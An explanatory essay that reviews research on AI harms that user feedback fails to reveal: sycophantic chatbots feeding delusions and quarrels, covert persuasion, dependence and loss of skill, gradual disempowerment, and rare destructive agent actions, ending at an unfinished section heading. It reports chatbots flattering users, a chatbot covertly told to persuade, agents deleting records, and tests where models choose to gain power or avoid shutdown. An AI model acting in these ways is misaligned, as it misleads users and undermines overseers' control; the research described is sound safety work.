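In the most extreme cases, people develop delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to themselves or their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,000 messages and 250 conversations per person. A thumbs-down on one answer could record very little of an experience that long.

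An AI model that labelled every message found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but the researchers also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5.

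These numbers can't show how common such spirals are. They also can't show that flattery caused them, because the study had no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed. The labels are imperfect too, since the model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 78% of the messages they checked.

The researchers found these people through an advertised survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists. In every case, the user or a relative had already recognised the harm. Someone who still believes they have discovered faster-than-light travel is unlikely to answer a survey about harm from chatbots, so the study probably missed the people least able to report a problem. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and only someone else could have reported that case.

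### Advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy can also affect people who have no delusions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

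The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, those who had been endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Conviction was 43 to 62% higher after the sycophantic reply, and willingness to repair the relationship was 21 to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect.

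Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. A developer who compared the two versions by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one, which made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. This makes it unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval, which may have made the other group unusually apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. In one of the paper's experiments, with 1,099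 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more than a neutral one did, or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but these results suggest that disapproval may explain a good part of the original difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an assigned chatbot or had none. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not become more certain of their views or less humble about them. They found the conversations more helpful, but by the end were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. If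 the effect is real, it would be very hard for users to report, because they would have no reason to connect a slight disappointment with friends to a chatbot they like.

### Whether users reward more flattery

The evidence suggests that feedback pushes chatbots towards sycophancy less strongly than it would if people always preferred the more flattering answer. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say that the sycophantic one understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful.

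Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same OpenAI model. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, the ordinary version was accurate 59.6% of the time, a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was accurate 81.9% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

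The four versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Users can also dislike extra flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants found an ordinary chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than one instructed to be more sycophantic. User feedback may therefore discourage a developer from making a chatbot much more sycophantic, as public complaints did after the GPT-4o update. But it gives the developer little reason to make the chatbot less sycophantic, and may count against a version that is.

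### Whether opinions drift apart

The same experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann provides the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic chatbots push people to extremes. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then made a final choice.

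The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposing leanings who talked to it ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence but did not drive people apart.

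A biased chatbot can still be informative. One that gives eight arguments for the user's side and five against may mention several the user had never considered. People who expect flattery can also discount it. On questions with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary AI made people somewhat more accurate, and those who used AI at least weekly moved further towards the other side than less frequent users.

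The study's results are reassuring about single decisions on subjects the researchers chose. They are weaker evidence about someone who returns every night to the same grievance, wants a particular answer and can keep asking until the chatbot gives it.

### Persuasion that users barely notice

A chatbot could also move many people's opinions in the same direction, either because its developer wanted it to or because of an unintended bias. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was hard to miss, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a much subtler approach.

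In one experiment, researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one, though the true effect of the latter could be zero.

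Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But the argument also did little to persuade the users it reached, moving their opinions by only about 0.068 standard deviations, according to Velez and colleagues' estimate. Users whose conversations offered more openings heard it more often but were no more persuaded. This may be because a brief aside is much less persuasive than a whole conversation about the subject.

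Bias may matter more on subjects that users raise themselves. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and, for some of them, biased it in favour of social media. Those users' opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. People ask chatbots about their health or their marriage without being paid, which gives a biased chatbot a similar opportunity to influence their opinions.

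Ordinary feedback would probably have missed the hidden persuasion. When asked directly in a survey, users in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (a difference of 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. The researchers could detect these small differences because they had a comparison group whose chatbot had no instruction to persuade. If a bias reaches every user at once, the developer has no comparison group, and any change in opinion could equally come from the news.

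Chatbots can also change beliefs for the better. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

Feedback may undervalue this benefit too, if people find a chatbot that disagrees with them less satisfying. The conspiracy trials have the same weakness as other persuasion experiments, because the researchers arranged the conversations and gave the chatbot the task of changing the participant's mind. In ordinary use, a person who believes in a conspiracy can instead ask the chatbot to confirm it, and Claude did confirm it for some of the users who asked.

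## Growing dependence and loss of skill

Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for help five times a week in January and forty times a week in December. Her usage record doesn't show whether she has handed over the dull parts of her job or lost the ability to do them herself.

### Why dependence looks like success

People return to a product and find more uses for it both when it is good and when they can't manage without it. Daily return rates counted in favour of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but they couldn't show whether people returned because the model helped them or because they had come to need it.

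Detecting a loss of skill requires seeing how users manage without the tool, which usage data doesn't show. If an accountant has forgotten how to reconcile a ledger, she will find out when the service is down and the developer has no usage to log. She may complain, but she will be asking for the service back, which sounds like praise for the product.

Frequent use can also accompany a real benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several universities in which students used a wellbeing app about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the app encouraged students to do things with other people in mind, such as expressing gratitude. Usage figures alone could not distinguish this app from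 a companion chatbot that kept its users at home.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on emotional dependence by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the user's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

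| Comparison | How people came to be in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and text | At random | For the same daily time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent |
| Personal topics and free choice | At random | For the same daily time, people given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent |
| Heavier and lighter use | By their own behaviour | Heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use |
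| End and start of the study | Everyone used a chatbot | People were slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of others |

The finding about heavy use attracts the most concern, but it is only a correlation. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The change over the month is even harder to interpret because the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the change could reflect holidays or the season.

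Even the randomised comparisons are somewhat harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted for time spent. People given the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Someone who spends 4.4 minutes a day is a typical text user but a light user of the engaging voice, so the adjustment compares somewhat different kinds of people.

Most participants were light users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who talked for longer, dependence was more strongly linked to use in the group given impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, than in the group that chose its own. A developer who looks for dependence only in emotional conversations may therefore miss some of it.

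### When liking falls and attachment grows

In two later trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth. They altered the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

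In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to four points. An A/B test that ended on the first day would have measured nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers typically train on short-term preferences, which overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

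Attachment followed a different course. Users of the warm versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use didn't discernibly improve their psychological or social health, and they didn't find the warm versions more helpful. A developer with such users could see its ratings slip while people kept coming back, and might reasonably conclude that the product still served them well.

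In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using it. Those who remained more engaged reported somewhat lower wellbeing, and the difference was mainly associated with spending less time with other people in person. The researchers argue that judging a product by how long and how often people use it can make it look successful and hide this loss of human contact.

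These people chose to use Character.AI, however, and the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced people's contact with friends or whether people who already had little contact turned to the chatbot. The most intensive users in the first survey were also less likely to answer the second, which left the least follow-up data on the people who were most important to follow.

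Returning to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, and other activities can also become habits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

### Doctors on the days without AI

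Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. If a doctor misses an adenoma, neither the doctor nor the patient knows, and any resulting cancer may not appear for years. The AI's supplier also has no data from days when the tool is off.

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients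 before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This design is useful because it measures an outcome that matters to patients, in the daily work of experienced doctors, but its weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

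The study also found that doctors using the AI detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before its introduction. If the AI helps at all, a loss of skill on unaided days doesn't easily explain this. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least five millimetres.

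| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and any harmful effect may fade once the tool is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had lost concentration rather than skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not improve their results. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real fall of about five points, which would be close to the Polish decline.

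### Students and programmers who practised with AI

Experiments on learning can isolate the cause better because researchers decide who gets the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

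KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares students who practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

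Anyone who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots were very successful. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference in test scores is good evidence that practising with the ordinary one harmed learning. The result for the other version shows that the harm depends on how the chatbot works. But four sessions can't show what happens over a school career, and these students were failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

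*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a study of 52 programmers, conducted at Anthropic. They had to write two short programs using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that they had never used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could produce the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

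Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

Participants who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, though both groups said they enjoyed the task. Survey questions about learning might therefore have revealed the problem, but questions about enjoyment alone would have missed it.

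A commentator quoted in InfoQ (2026) argued that the study shows how AI affects learning something new but provides little evidence about programming ability in general. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested people immediately after the task. A programmer who used Trio every day for a month might catch up, or might keep delegating and never learn it.

An even shorter experiment shows how hard it is to know what such tests measure. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and the others solved 74%. But the rules for excluding weak participants had favoured the group without AI. When the researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people,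 the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the remaining gap probably reflects missed practice or lower motivation, particularly as pay didn't depend on correct answers. The gap might disappear after a few more problems, or it might grow if people use the AI every day. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether a lost skill matters

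Losing a skill may be harmless if the tool stays available. Many people have become worse at navigating since they began using GPS, but most still get where they are going. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated (but not AI) system for more than a decade. By the time it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their employer may still have been better off while they had the system.

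In colonoscopy, whether the benefit of AI outweighs the loss of skill depends on how often the AI is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose that, compared with before it adopted AI, a hospital's detection rate is eight points higher when the AI is on and six points lower when it is off. Its patients as a group then benefit if the AI is on for more than 43% of examinations, and a hospital that always has it on loses nothing.

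The calculation is less favourable to the AI if doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already become worse at working unaided, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest may have happened in some trials. If the true gain over the doctors' original performance is only two points, the AI has to be on for more than 75% of examinations for its benefit to outweigh the loss of skill. Nobody knows the true gain, but the calculation shows that a measured loss of skill isn't enough reason to reject a tool.

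The argument that losing a skill matters little while AI is available is weakest for the skills people need to check the AI's work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails. People who depend on AI to write code need this skill when the AI makes a mistake.

If users lose the skill to notice faults, a fall in complaints becomes a less reliable sign that an AI system has improved. For example, if a programmer used to notice 60 of every 100 faults in an AI's code but notices only 40 after two years of delegating, reports could fall by a third even though the code is no better.

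### Seeing a slow decline

Even a direct test of skill can take a long time to reveal a gradual loss. Suppose a programmer takes a monthly test without AI. Their underlying score falls by 0.5 points a month, but each result varies by about five points because of sleep, mood and the choice of questions. The usual way to estimate the trend is to fit a straight line through the results.

| Length of record | Total decline | True monthly change | Typical chance error in the estimate |
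|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 points | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 6 points | −0.5 | 0.42 |
| 24 months | 12 points | −0.5 | 0.15 |

After a quarter, the chance error is seven times the decline, so the programmer could easily appear to be improving. After a year, the decline and the error are about the same size. After two years, the decline is more than three times the error and hard to dismiss as chance, but by then the programmer has lost 12 points.

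Testing many people would reveal the decline sooner. If 10,000 programmers took the test each month, their individual ups and downs would mostly cancel out, and the average would vary by only about 0.05 points. A fall of 0.5 points would be obvious after a month or two. But the average can also fall because the questions got harder or less experienced people joined the profession, and testing more programmers doesn't rule out those causes.

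Researchers would normally test for loss of skill by comparing users with similar people who don't use the tool. Once nearly everyone uses it, the few who don't are unlikely to be similar. They may be close to retirement, work on unusual systems or object to AI on principle. Even paying people to go without it may not work. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 25 to 35% of participants used AI when they weren't supposed to, and a warning didn't solve the problem. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

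No one can go back and test what people could do before they had the tool, and usage logs are no substitute. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of reliance on Claude, but they examined each conversation separately, so they could not track how a person changed over time. Measuring a slow loss of skill requires testing the same people repeatedly without AI, starting before most of them depend on it.

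### From individual skill to influence over society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebels or seizes power.

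Each step toward dependence on AI could look like progress. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI cuts its costs, and its customers may be delighted with the lower prices. But the accountants lose bargaining power, because a threat to strike means little when the company no longer needs them. On this view, society's own forms of feedback weaken as the problem grows.

The main objection is that people would notice and intervene. Mass unemployment is much easier to notice than a half-point fall in a monthly test score, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because severe economic or political disruption could slow AI development.

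Even a country that saw the danger might hesitate to slow down alone. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier warning by Critch and Russell that competition could push institutions to automate so they can operate faster and make deals with other automated companies. This pressure makes the scenario possible, but it doesn't show that voters and governments would fail to act together while they still could.

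The experiments on skill can't establish whether dependence on AI reduces people's political influence, because a programmer can do badly on a quiz about the Python library Trio without losing any. It would be more relevant to measure whether governments become less responsive to voters as a larger share of tax revenue comes from automated companies and a smaller share from wages.

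## Rare actions with severe consequences

An AI agent can delete a company's records in seconds, whereas a programmer who relies on AI can lose skill for a year or more before a test shows it. The deletion may be the developer's first evidence that such a failure was possible.

### Why frequent failures teach faster

Suppose customers run 10 million agent sessions a day. One fault garbles a table in 1 in every 1,000 sessions, and another deletes a customer's records in 1 in every 10 million.

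The table fault happens 10,000 times a day. Even if only one affected user in 1,000 reports it, the developer gets ten reports a day, each about a problem that wasted a few minutes of somebody's time. The developer can release a fix on Tuesday and have a fair idea by Friday whether it worked.

The deletion fault happens about once a day. If the developer takes 30 days to find the cause and keeps the product running, about 30 customers lose their records. A trial before release would probably have missed the fault, too. In 100,000 trial sessions, the developer would see about 100 garbled tables but have only a 1% chance of seeing a deletion.

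A disaster that happens once in ten billion sessions would take almost three years to appear, on average. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The developer then doesn't have to foresee every difficult case. When people start to use the system in a new way, it may behave badly for a while, for example by garbling tables, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the total harm becomes large.

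In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can cause harm that later corrections cannot repair. Christiano roughly divides the problem of making AI do what people want into a low-stakes part and "handling catastrophes", and starts with the low-stakes part because he knows how to define it.

His formal version shows what the low-stakes argument depends on. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before the developer can retrain it on the first of them, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an AI that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

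ρ × *k* × √*T*

An AI that makes 100 times as many decisions would then have only ten times the total shortfall, or a tenth as much per decision. But this is reassuring only if ρ × *k*, roughly the harm the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could shut down a hospital's computers, ρ would be too large even if the developer retrained the AI after every decision.

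A developer or customer can also reduce these quantities without improving the model. Daily backups reduce ρ, because a deletion then destroys a day's work instead of the whole archive. A monitor that can pause an agent has much the same effect as reducing *k*.

The argument has weaknesses even where the stakes are low. Mathematicians can prove this kind of bound only for models simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. The argument also assumes that the developer can tell good decisions from bad ones, and user approval is an unreliable way to do that. Christiano warns that minor decisions could add up to disaster if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

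### What a clean record shows

A developer whose agents have completed a million sessions without a disaster can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about three per million sessions. This calculation, known as the rule of three, assumes that sessions are independent and equally risky.

If each session has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, the probability that *n* sessions all pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

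(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a million sessions pass without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 per million. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. At ten million sessions a day, the bound allows an average of up to 30 disasters a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a million clean sessions aren't enough to establish that.

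By the same rule, a developer needs three years without a disaster to rule out a rate of one a year. Having more customers doesn't shorten the wait, because the developer collects sessions faster but also has to rule out a lower rate per session to keep disasters below one a year.

These figures assume that the sessions are independent. A million sessions might come from 1,000 customers who each ran a different job 1,000 times. If the danger depends on the job, the developer has tested only 1,000 jobs, and the bound for a new job is closer to 3 per 1,000.

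The rule also holds only if the system and its use stay the same. A customer who lets an agent edit a copy of a database in March may trust it with the live one by June, and the March sessions are then little evidence of how much damage a mistake would do. Finally, the rule holds only if somebody would have noticed a disaster, since a session that led to a break-in still counts as clean if nobody has traced the break-in to the agent.

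When a developer releases a new model, the old model's safety record only partly applies to it. Successive models share much of their training, and customers keep the same backups and permissions, but nobody knows how much of the record carries over. Suppose a developer replaces its model every 90 days, after 900 million sessions without a disaster. Even if the next model is exactly as safe, that record is consistent with up to three disasters in the next 90 days. If only a tenth of the record still applies, it is consistent with up to 30.

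### The case of self-driving cars

Engineers had to deal with rare but severe failures in self-driving cars before chatbots were common. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

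That calculation assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

Milder failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so around four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars did no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety against fatal crashes by test driving alone and would need other methods, though some uncertainty would remain even then.

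Real fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's cars have driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver, either carrying passengers or on the way to them, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an article from the technology trade association NetChoice. Even if no one had died in a crash over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

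Crash rates can be compared after fewer miles of driving than death rates, because crashes are more frequent. The Drive's *Waymo’s self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. At the human rate, about half a death would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a comparison.

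Missing mileage data also limited the study. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US companies must report crashes but not the number of miles they drive. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. Similarly, a list of AI incidents can't be used to calculate an incident rate if it leaves out the number of sessions.

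Similar car crashes cause both injuries and deaths, and there are about 70 reported injuries for every death, so car makers can use injuries to estimate the risk of deaths. But knowing how often an AI agent garbles tables is almost no help in predicting whether it will delete a database. AI developers therefore need either to find milder events that have the same cause as the disaster or to measure the chance of the disaster before it happens.

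### Measuring the chance before the event

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An ordinary safety test takes one answer to each question and records whether it was harmful. But a model's answers vary, so a question it refused in the test might still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of such an answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, for one particular wording of the answer, by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives each successive word.

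The researchers then use the most dangerous questions in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set would be. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that the top scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the rarity of interest, and convert the result back into a probability.

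The table gives a hypothetical example based on a test with 1,000 questions.

| How rare such a question is | Chance that one answer is harmful | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first two chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third. A straight line means it keeps shrinking by a third with each further step. With one answer per question, the test would almost certainly have found no harmful answers, yet the worst of 100,000 questions would produce one about once in 60 tries.

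User feedback doesn't show how often the same question would get an unsafe answer, however many people provide it. Someone who gets a safe answer can't know that the question would get an unsafe one once in 60 tries, so they have nothing to report.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

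The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The researchers also tried forecasting actions that nobody had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power or avoid being switched off. They forecast the highest chance, across the sets of instructions, that the model would choose that option, and were off by five percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where the small test had found no instructions that made the model prefer that option, the error was 14 points.

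These results are promising for a developer that knows what to look for. But the experiments extended the forecasts by a factor of at most 1,000. At that ratio, a test of 1,000 questions would support a forecast for only a million, a tenth of a day's use in the earlier example. The line also depends on only ten scores, so luck can affect it. The small and large sets of questions came from the same source, so the experiments didn't test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt.

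A developer also has to name the behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. Sampling one answer 500 times takes much less time and computing power than repeating a task on which an agent works for three days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating very small elicitation probabilities differently, by sampling from a model's internal activity, and suggests that its estimates could feed into these forecasts. This may help with measurement, but the developer still has to choose which behaviour to look for.

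### The model that OpenAI paused

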